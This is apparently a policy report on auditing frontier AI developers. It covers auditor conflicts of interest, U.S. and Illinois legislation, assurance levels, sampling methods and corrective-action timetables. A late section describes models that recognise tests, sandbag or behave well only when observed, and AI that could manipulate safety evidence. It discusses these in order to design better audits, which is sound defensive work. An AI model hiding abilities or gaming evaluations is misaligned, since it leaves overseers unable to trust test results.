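Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low figure. Under the new system, the share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found that it had fallen by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the factories under the new system. The dirtiest factories had cut their emissions the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

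Duflo and colleagues found that the same audit firm reported more truthfully at factories that had not chosen it than at factories that had. They could make this comparison because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the second year. The result is therefore not explained by honest firms being more willing to join the new system.

The higher fee alone cannot explain the result either. The researchers estimate that proper measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per factory, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. A profit-maximising auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings, at the risk that a back-check would expose it.

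The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. And an auditor paid too little could not afford to take the samples. The researchers found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year.

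### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and the market for auditing frontier developers differs from Gujarat's in several ways.

The conflict of interest is probably worse in a small market. A Gujarat audit team could take up to 15 factories a year, so a busy team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. If four qualified firms shared six developers, each would have one or two clients, and a firm that lost one could lose half or all of its income. This strengthens the case for a central pool.

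Random assignment would achieve less, however, because a developer that knows all four firms can try to please all of them, for instance by offering consulting work to the firms or jobs to their staff. The pool's rules would therefore have to bar members from doing other business with any developer. Yearly rotation would also let every firm see a developer's secrets within a few years, and each new team would need months to learn how the company works. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which the developer could not shorten or extend, would be more practical.

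Back-checks need the biggest changes. Checking a random 20% of readings keeps every auditor alert when there are hundreds of factories. But if there were only six audits a year, each with a 20% chance of being checked, there would be a 26% chance that none was checked. A second firm should instead check part of every audit, such as one test and one set of meeting records.

A pollution reading also has a right answer, so two competent engineers should get nearly the same figure. Two AI auditors should agree on whether the novices had two hours or eight, but they could honestly disagree about whether the filters reduce risk enough. Paying auditors for accuracy would suit the factual parts of a compliance audit. In an adequacy assessment, it might reward them for guessing what the second reviewer will think.

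The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and factories might have found ways around the new rules given more time. It is still strong evidence that the same audit firm behaves differently when the client cannot choose, pay or dismiss it. It cannot show how large the improvement would be at AI developers.

The industry might create a pool if Congress doesn't. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could collect a levy and assign auditors, but the developers would control it unless a government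 agency approved its rules and budget.

### Conflict rules, licences and immunity

The adequacy assessments proposed in the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, are uncomfortably similar to the old Gujarat system. In both, the company hires a government-approved auditor, and the government can withdraw its approval. The bill has stronger safeguards than Gujarat had, and they differ between the two kinds of audit.

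| Safeguard | Compliance auditor | Independent verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | None | Licence from the Under Secretary |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Must show that it is independent of the AI industry and report its sources of funding |
| Pay | May not depend on the results | Left to the Under Secretary's regulations |
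| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety | The Under Secretary reviews its methods and its staff's qualifications |
| Removal | The developer can hire a different firm the next year | The Under Secretary must revoke the licence in certain cases |
| Lawsuits after a catastrophe | No special protection | Immune from almost all claims |

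Illinois will also require an independent auditor from 2028 and let the developer choose whom to hire. A developer preparing for that audit could write the bill's rules on financial ties, pay and competence into its contract with the auditor now.

The bill's rules for compliance auditors have gaps. It doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but a large consulting contract might not. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The bill also requires the audit report to disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest but doesn't forbid those conflicts, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year could still lead the audit.

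*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), would close some of these gaps. It recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms to make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

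The threat of losing the licence is more serious for verification organisations than it was for auditors in Gujarat. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organisation's licence if its plan was misleading, it lost its independence, or a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, the organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate repairs that the developer failed to make. This gives organisations a strong reason to look for problems. It might also encourage them to recommend every repair they can think of to protect their licences, which would make it harder for developers to see which repairs matter.

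If only two or three organisations had licences, an Under Secretary might tolerate poor work rather than revoke one, because the organisation's clients would have nowhere else to go. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed organisations exist, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. These reports could alert Congress to a shortage but would not themselves increase the number of auditors.

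The immunity clause is the most generous part of the scheme. If a model causes a catastrophe, nobody could sue the licensed organisation that assessed it, except over a death or serious injury caused by the organisation's wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an organisation that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Because the exception doesn't cover financial losses, a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the organisation, even if the organisation had lied.

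There is good reason to give auditors some protection from liability. An auditor that earns a few million dollars from an assessment could face claims for billions, so few firms would apply for a licence and insurers might refuse to cover those that did. But the fear of lawsuits is one of the main reasons financial auditors are careful. Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection that would apply only if the auditor followed established best practice and would avoid leaving a gap in liability. Congress could also cap damages at a multiple of the audit fee, which would keep the risk insurable without removing it.

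The Under Secretary's power to order ad hoc assessments could serve as a back-check, since the bill seems to allow a different licensed organisation to repeat the earlier work. If the Under Secretary used this power to recheck part of every developer's assessment on unannounced dates, the scheme would be much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. The bill doesn't specify who would pay for these repeat assessments, so the Under Secretary would need a budget for them.

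### The Anthropic draft and the accord

In October 2026 Politico published details of a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce, but would not need a licence, and would periodically examine a developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for compliance auditors.

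Registration would let the government know who the evaluators are, but nobody would have to decide whether they are competent and independent, as a licence requires. Under the Anthropic draft, a developer could presumably choose a registered firm with little experience. The rule on payment would not help much, because evaluators would still hope to be hired again, as Gujarat's auditors did.

Registration's one real advantage is that evaluators could start at once, without waiting for a slow or hostile official to license them. Congress could get most of the benefits of both registration and licensing by letting an applicant work under a provisional licence if the office had not decided within, say, 90 days.

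The draft angered many safety advocates, although much of the criticism concerned its limits on when the government could block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" the company had publicly advocated since June. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, added that the draft put those ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some measures Anthropic would like in law.

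Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company might circulate a compromise instead of its ideal law, but he considers this one unacceptable and objects to Anthropic offering it as a starting point for negotiations. His objection seems fair for the rules on evaluators, because a stronger bill was already before Congress and other developers can easily support weaker terms when a company known for its concern about safety proposes them. Anthropic has since promised to revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

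The White House Accord asks for less than the draft does. Each company hires its own auditor, and the one-page text has no rules on the auditor's pay, qualifications or other business with the company. Shortly before the accord, Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, said in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that voluntary steps of this kind were good but depended on the companies' goodwill. A White House official gave the opposite view in the same article, saying that the companies have the most expertise and can slow their own models if they think the situation is dire.

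Under the accord, the main protection against a weak auditor is the board committee that receives the auditor's reports. A developer could also have this committee appoint and pay the auditor. American law has required the audit committees of listed companies to do this for financial auditors since 2002. The committee could agree a three-year contract, pay each year's fee in advance and publish its reasons if it dismisses the auditor early. All six companies could adopt these terms before the 31 December deadline, although a common pool would make the auditor more independent.

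### Who could do the work

The White House's December list of commitments, as Stan describes it, names no auditor for any of the six companies. Some companies may already have signed contracts with auditors without announcing them. The candidate auditors fall into a few groups, none of which has all the necessary skills.

Nonprofit testing groups know the models best. METR, for example, investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined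 after the investigation ended. Another METR employee came directly from Anthropic.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models. Both points are true, but these people still have a conflict of interest. Requiring them to wait a year before auditing a former employer would be a reasonable compromise. A longer wait might exclude most of the qualified people.

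Contractors and professional firms have more staff and fewer personal ties to the developers. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complains that many evaluations concentrate on performance and don't measure things like how often a model writes insecure software. Large accounting firms know how to check records and interview staff, but they would have to hire people who can judge tests of a model's biological or hacking abilities. They may also sell consulting services to the developers they audit.

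The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It develops proposals and standards for audits and urges companies and governments to adopt them, but it does not sell audits to developers. AVERI led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. It proposes a programme to accredit auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve this body's standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that might do the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so a regulator should seek other opinions before adopting the details.

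The shortage of people may be harder to solve than the shortage of firms. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. If each of the six companies needed ten such experts, they would need 60 in the same month, and the developers would also be competing to employ them. Subcontracting could help, because the FRONTIER Act would let a licensed organisation give parts of an assessment to specialists. Those specialists would have to follow the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the organisation would stay responsible for the whole report. An accounting firm could then check the company's decisions and hire a testing group to examine its models.

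Amodei has suggested placing outside evaluators inside the company permanently, with access similar to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. They would then not have to relearn how the company works each year. Chiodo objects that evaluators who work and socialise with the company's staff will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Bank regulators have a similar problem with examiners who work inside large banks, and one remedy is to move them to a different bank every few years. There are so few AI developers that a good evaluator might soon have worked at all of them.

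### When the government should audit directly

Governments do some audits themselves and leave others to private firms. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, including aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. For each system, they looked at who designed the audits, who collected the evidence and who judged it.

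Public bodies did more of the work where the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, and outsiders could suffer serious harm. They were also more involved in industries with few companies. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

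By these criteria, the government should run the pathogen exercise itself. The results could help a terrorist, the test is expensive, nobody knows exactly which score is dangerous, and the victims would be people with no connection to the company. A private firm can check whether the score reached the board, because that takes ordinary audit skills and reveals little that an attacker could use. Stein and colleagues similarly recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that examine a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision would handle governance, security and tests that need only ordinary access to the model. A public body could appoint some of these auditors from a pool, choosing each firm for its expertise.

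The researchers recorded who audits in each industry but did not measure whether the audits worked, an important limit that they acknowledge. Governments may certify aircraft closely because of the industry's history, and private auditors might have done the job equally well. The four conditions are still sensible reasons for public involvement, since each makes a bad private audit harder for outsiders to notice or more harmful if they miss it.

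A public auditor can also have conflicts of interest. A government that buys a developer's models for its armed forces, or wants its national companies to beat foreign rivals, may not welcome a report that delays a release. Giving the audit office a fixed budget and its director a fixed term would help, as would keeping the office separate from the agencies that buy or promote AI.

Direct audits would also need far more public staff than most governments have for this work. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees, comparable to nuclear safety. A government could start with a smaller group that tests models for biological and hacking abilities and repeats part of each private audit. Because frontier developers are few, a few dozen specialists could examine each company's most dangerous model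 every year.

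## Carrying out the audit

An audit of a frontier developer goes through much the same stages whether a private firm or a government office does the work. The auditor first settles the scope (the models, dates and decisions to examine) and the criteria for judging them. The auditor then obtains access, tests the company's controls, decides how serious any failures are, and writes and signs a report. A control is a step in the company's work meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a rule that somebody must sign a test result before a release.

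### Compliance, adequacy or both

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares the company's records with a written rule. An adequacy assessment is harder and takes more expertise, because the auditor also has to judge whether a test would have revealed the danger.

Anthropic has separate outside reviews for its compliance and its reasoning about risk. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still limits the roughly annual third-party review to whether the company followed its main procedures. Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report comment on its reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk, which comes close to an adequacy assessment.

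But Anthropic has to commission such a review only if the report covers a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at other times. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, and they work mainly from the report and the company's answers to their questions. They could spot a weak argument about the pathogen exercise described in earlier sections, but they might never learn that the novices had only two hours.

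G42 has also promised annual external reviews "to ensure compliance", along with internal governance audits. It launched its framework in February 2025 (Cabral, 2025, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require an adequacy assessment in addition to the annual compliance audit, but only for very large developers. The two would overlap somewhat, because the developer's summary of each adequacy assessment would have to include the verification organisation's finding on whether the company followed its framework. The two audit teams could save time by sharing release records, as long as each reached its own conclusions.

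Illinois requires only a compliance audit, but the auditor must check compliance with the act's entire section on frameworks, which also covers the framework's contents, the public reports on new models and the accuracy of the company's statements about risk. The federal bill's compliance audit covers only whether the developer followed its own framework. A developer that commissions an audit voluntarily could start with compliance and add an adequacy assessment of its one or two most important tests.

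The auditor also has to decide which version of a framework to apply. Anthropic's version 2.2 was still in force at the start of 2026, four new versions took effect between February and May, and version 3.4 followed in July (Anthropic, 2026). An auditor reviewing the whole year would need at least six versions, and would have to judge each decision by the version in force when it was made. The auditor should also check whether the company changed a rule shortly before it would have broken the old one.

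Finally, the scope should cover more than the best-known model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may also run preview versions for partners, custom versions for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the public product could assess it accurately and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company. The contract should therefore require a full list of models in use and let the auditor widen the scope if something looks wrong.

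### Promises too vague to break

Judging a company against its own promises can reward it for making vague promises. Suppose Developer A promises to give novices a full day for the pathogen exercise, and Developer B promises to run "appropriate" tests. Both give the novices two hours. The auditor has to report a breach at A but probably can't report one at B, although both ran the same poor test. A's lawyers may then advise it to make its promises as vague as B's.

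Such wording is already common. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Legal penalties may make this worse, because a precise promise is easier to violate and California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

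The law can set minimum contents for frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including danger thresholds, safeguards, decisions on release and extensive internal use, the security of model weights, and incident response. A developer that left one out would break the law, and the auditor would have to report any material breach. But the act only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so B's single sentence about appropriate tests might comply.

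The FRONTIER Act has a similar list but would also have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements by regulation. The regulation could require every danger threshold to come with a test method, a pass mark and the name of the person who decides. Requirements that specific would answer most of the objection.

Safety policies are sometimes vague for honest reasons. Anthropic argues in its policy that it can't yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But a company that doesn't know the right pass mark can still promise that a named person will choose it by a set date and write down the reasons before seeing the results. An auditor can check each part of that promise.

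Auditors can also refuse to count an untestable commitment as kept. Their report could sort the company's commitments into those it kept, those it broke and those too vague to test. If 30 of B's 80 commitments were too vague to test, B's report would look worse than A's, which would show a single breach. An adequacy assessment deals with the problem more directly, because the assessor can call the two-hour test inadequate at both companies.

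### Access and confidentiality

Illinois developers will have to give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything they publish with redactions. The act does not expressly mention staff or computer systems, so the auditor should write interviews and system access into the contract. The FRONTIER Act would add both and require the company to provide access promptly.

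Both texts allow the developer to restrict note-taking and copying, to require the auditor to work on its premises, and to impose confidentiality. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to defend a conclusion six months later. The auditor could keep the working papers in a locked cabinet at the developer's office, provided the developer can't open it and the auditor can always return to it.

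The federal bill would limit the restrictions more tightly for adequacy assessments, requiring them to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The verification organisation would also have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Illinois has neither rule. Its auditors must describe the information they reviewed, but they should also describe what the company refused to show them.

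Giving outsiders access does create security risks. Someone who stole a model's weights through an auditor could run the model without the developer's filters. Even the answer key to a biology test may contain information that nobody should publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest several precautions from other industries:

- Different auditors examine different parts of the company, so that no one person sees everything.
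- A "clean team", of the kind companies use in mergers, sees the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.
- The auditor tests the model in a secure environment that prevents copying.

A secure environment should also stop the developer from watching the tests, so that it can't prepare its next model for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried PySyft, software that protects both sides in this way, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. For now, auditors of the largest models will probably have to rely on supervised rooms, monitored computers and strict contracts.

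The developer should also agree not to keep the auditor's test questions or train models on them. The auditor can hide a unique marker, known as a canary, among the questions. If a later model can reproduce the marker, the developer has probably used the questions in training.

A company may still refuse to hand over evidence. If it does so without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning they count the missing evidence against the company. For example, if the company won't show the test record for a release, the auditor would treat that release as untested.

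### Four levels of assurance

Audits with the same title can support very different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell how much to trust a report. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; selected documents and interviews | Can find glaring problems, but relies heavily on the company's word | $300,000 to $600,000 |
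| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | Can find carelessness and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; a right to examine anything | Can find most concealment and corner-cutting | Several million dollars a year |
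| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Can find deliberate deception even by a company with large resources | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. It predicted that AAL-2 audits would become possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways of protecting secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January. It suggested that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments.

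Brundage and colleagues conclude that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they tested a model once without checking later versions. Few examined how the developer made decisions. Contracts were confidential, and developers sometimes didn't name their evaluators. The paper, which has co-authors from METR, counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

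The levels are useful mainly because they discourage readers from treating a three-week test as an assessment of the whole company. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act uses them. An Illinois auditor has to assess the company's internal controls, which would be hard to do well at AAL-1. The federal bill's adequacy assessments would be continuous and come with broad rights of access, much like AAL-3. If Congress passed the bill, the first verification organisations might have legal access to almost everything before they had the methods to use it fully.

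### From a promise to a sample

Suppose a developer's framework promises to release nothing without a signed safeguard test. To test this promise, the auditor can list every case in which the control should have worked (the population) and identify those in which it didn't (the exceptions).

| Step | In this example |
|---|---|
| Promise | No release without a signed safeguard test |
| Control | The release system blocks each new version until the head of safeguards signs a record that this version passed |
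| Population | Last year's 10 model releases and 600 smaller changes, such as new tools, filter settings and versions for single customers |
| Sample | All 10 releases, and 59 of the 600 changes chosen at random |
| Evidence | The signed record, the test results and the server log showing when the version went live |
| Exception | A missing or late signature, a test of the wrong version, or a failed test |

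The auditor and the company have to agree on what counts as a release before anyone looks at the records. The auditor should press for a definition that includes changes to safeguards as well as new models, because turning off a filter for one large customer could be more dangerous than releasing a new model. If the company insists that its promise covers only the ten new models, the auditor should note this in the report.

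The auditor then checks whether the control could work, for example by trying to push an unsigned version through a copy of the release system. If any engineer can override the block, the control is weak even if nobody has done so.

The auditor then draws a random sample of the changes. If a fraction p of the changes are exceptions, the chance that a sample of n includes none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5% and n at 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so a company with a failure rate of 5% or more would get a clean sample less than one time in twenty. Auditors therefore say that 59 items without an exception give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. With 58 items, the chance of a clean sample is 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

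This result is weaker than it may sound, because a 5% failure rate would mean 30 changes a year without a proper test. One exception among the 59 would raise the upper limit from 5% to about 8%. To allow for one exception and keep the limit at 5%, the auditor would have to plan a sample of 93 from the start. Drawing extra items only after a bad result would make the stated confidence misleading.

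The method needs at least 59 cases, so it doesn't work for the ten model releases. The auditor can check all ten and be sure about those, if the records are genuine. But ten clean releases are weak evidence about the eleventh. A process that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of producing ten clean releases in a row, and one that fails 25% of the time has about a 6% chance. The company may also have changed its procedures between releases. For major releases, the auditor therefore has to rely more on how hard the control is to bypass than on how often it has worked before.

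Failures missing from the auditor's list of changes are a bigger problem. Suppose staff release another 40 changes without using the release system, and the auditor takes the list from that system. The true failure rate is at least 40 out of 640, or more than 6%, but the auditor would miss those 40 changes even if they checked all 600 on the list. The auditor should build the list from an independent source, such as server logs of every version that customers or employees used, and investigate any version that the release system doesn't show.

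Forged or backdated signatures are harder to find, because the records look normal. If the auditor recognised only half of the exceptions, a true rate of 5% would look like 2.5%, and the sample would have to grow from 59 to 119 to give the same chance of finding one. Timestamps that the head of safeguards can't edit would help more than a larger sample.

Software could also compare the signature and release times for all 600 changes. The auditors could then use their sample for questions that need judgment, reading the 59 test records closely to assess whether each test suited the change.

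### Judging exceptions

The auditor has to find the cause of an exception before deciding how much it matters. Suppose one of the 59 changes went live four hours before the signature. If the version had already passed its test and a clerk had entered the wrong release time, the exception is minor. If an engineer overrode the block and nobody noticed, it is serious even if no harm followed, because the next person to do so might release something dangerous.

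In October 2024, Anthropic listed on its policy page several ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

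An auditor would probably agree about the three days. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a low score from a weak test doesn't show that the model is safe. Anthropic disclosed this problem in an internal report and thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated the model. Anthropic may have been right, but an auditor should repeat some of the tests with the missing techniques before accepting that conclusion.

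The auditor should look just as closely at the remedy. Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The explanation is reasonable, but with the longer interval a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for up to three months longer. A report that marked the lapse as "resolved" would leave out this trade-off.

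Illinois auditors will have to decide whether a developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations". The act's definitions cover neither term, so the auditor and the board committee should agree on examples before testing begins. One untested release of a model above a danger threshold should count as material, even if the other 609 releases and changes fully complied. Ten late signatures on trivial changes might not, unless they showed that people had stopped taking the rule seriously.

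The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft report. Its lawyers will probably read the draft closely because, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns, audit findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits. The law firm advises developers to consider in advance how legal privilege applies to the audit. The auditor can keep each draft, the company's objections, and the reasons for any change, to make it harder for the company to use corrections to pressure the auditor.

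### What an Illinois report must contain

The Illinois act requires the auditor's report to include seven things. The right-hand column shows what each might look like for the example developer.

| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied | "Yes, except for one release" |
| Any material deviations, with explanations and recommendations | An engineer bypassed the block; the company should remove that permission |
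| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the designation and empowerment of senior staff | The head of safeguards can refuse to sign, but reports to the head of research |
| The people involved in the audit | The lead auditor, two testers and a biosecurity specialist |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among the team | One tester worked for the developer until last year |
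| The method and the nature of the information reviewed | 10 releases, 59 random changes, server logs and 14 interviews |
| The lead auditor's signature certifying the results | A named person, not just the firm |

The third item could be the most useful. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that the law does not define "internal controls" beyond the reference to senior personnel. An auditor could meet the requirement by checking an organisation chart, or could find out whether the people on it have any power. In the example, the auditor would ask how often the head of safeguards refused to sign and what happened next. A year without a refusal would be hard to interpret, but the auditor should be able to tell from the records of failed tests whether the researchers fixed problems before asking for a signature.

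The act does not require audit reports to state a level of assurance, but Brundage and colleagues recommend that every report include one. They also recommend stating the conditions under which the findings hold, such as a specific model version and set of filters. Without these details, a reader might assume that a report on last spring's model also covers the one released in autumn.

The FRONTIER Act would require the person signing an adequacy report to certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing material, that the assessing organisation was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the assessment followed the regulations. An Illinois auditor could adopt the same wording voluntarily. Illinois developers must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a later investigator could check what the lead auditor signed.

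### When the tests themselves are unreliable

An auditor can more easily confirm that a safeguard test took place than judge whether its result means anything. The test may not measure the danger it is meant to measure. In the pathogen exercise, for instance, novices who do well on a harmless imitation might still fail with real materials, and a skilled team might need help with different steps.

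Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of only repeating the company's, and write down their questions and pass marks before they see any results. Auditors should also test a version of the model without its safeguards, to find out how dangerous it could be if someone got past them. Two teams could judge the same evidence separately, which would show how much a conclusion depends on who reaches it. These steps would catch careless tests and biased readings of the results, but auditors may still have to report that the available tests can't settle the question.

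A model that recognises a test could hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only when observed. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves safely in 59 test conversations because it recognises them as tests, the auditor can learn little about how it behaves with customers, however carefully the auditor chose the sample.

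Auditors can make their tests more realistic and compare the results with logs of ordinary use. They can also look for signs that a model is holding back if they have access to its internal workings, and try to bring out an ability it didn't show if they have permission to train it further. None of these methods is conclusive, but an auditor who can only send questions to a model has few ways to tell whether it lacks an ability or is hiding it, which is a strong argument for AAL-2.

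Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a safety assessment, developers across the industry should thoroughly analyse whether those systems could have manipulated the evidence. An auditor could apply the same principle now by noting which test records a model wrote, graded or summarised, and having people check a random sample against the original data. Until tests improve, developers should also keep safeguards that would still work if a reassuring result were wrong, such as limits on what a model can access and monitoring that it can't switch off.

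## Acting on the findings

An audit report reduces risk only if the company changes what it does. The FRONTIER Act would give very large developers a timetable for responding to an adequacy assessment but not to the annual compliance audit, so a developer could publish the compliance auditor's recommendations and ignore them. DLA Piper lists no duty to respond under the Illinois act either.

### From the report to a repair

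Suppose a verification organisation concludes that two hours is too short for the pathogen exercise, and recommends allowing eight hours and retesting every model that passed the short version. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the organisation sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the government doesn't have to rely on the company's account of the findings. The bill doesn't assign tasks within the company. The right-hand column below shows one sensible way to divide the work for a report that arrives on 1 June.

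| Deadline | What the bill requires | Who should own it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The report arrives | The chief risk officer sends it to the board committee and names an owner for each finding |
| 15 June (14 days) | The developer sends the organisation its plan | The head of testing writes the plan, and the risk officer challenges it |
| 22 June (7 days after the plan) | The organisation gives a signed opinion on whether the plan is enough | The committee's chair receives the opinion directly |
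| 1 July (30 days after the report) | The developer reports to the Under Secretary and publishes a summary and a redacted copy | The risk officer files the report, the general counsel proposes redactions, and the committee approves both |
| No fixed date | The bill sets no deadline for finishing the repair | The head of testing makes the repair, and internal audit checks it |

The 30 days start when the report arrives, not when the opinion does. A company that takes the full two weeks to send its plan could have only nine days left to improve it after an unfavourable opinion, so it would do better to send the plan in the first week.

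A useful plan names an action, the person responsible, a date and the evidence that will show the work is complete, because a plan to "strengthen testing" gives the organisation little to judge. It should also cover the period before the repair. The longer test takes about two weeks, so its results may not be ready by 15 June. The company could keep stronger filters on the affected models until the results are ready.

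The company also has to find out why the test was too short. If a manager ignored the written procedure to meet a launch date, rewriting the procedure won't help. The company could instead set up the testing software to block results from sessions shorter than the procedure requires, unless the risk officer signs off on them.

The main weakness of this timetable is that the developer must describe its repairs, but no clause plainly requires it to make them. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules on auditors' licences and may refer only to auditors. A developer could face a fine for sending no plan or a materially false one. But if it truthfully reported that it would keep the two-hour test, the organisation could call that inadequate, and the developer would pass the opinion on to the government and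 keep using the test.

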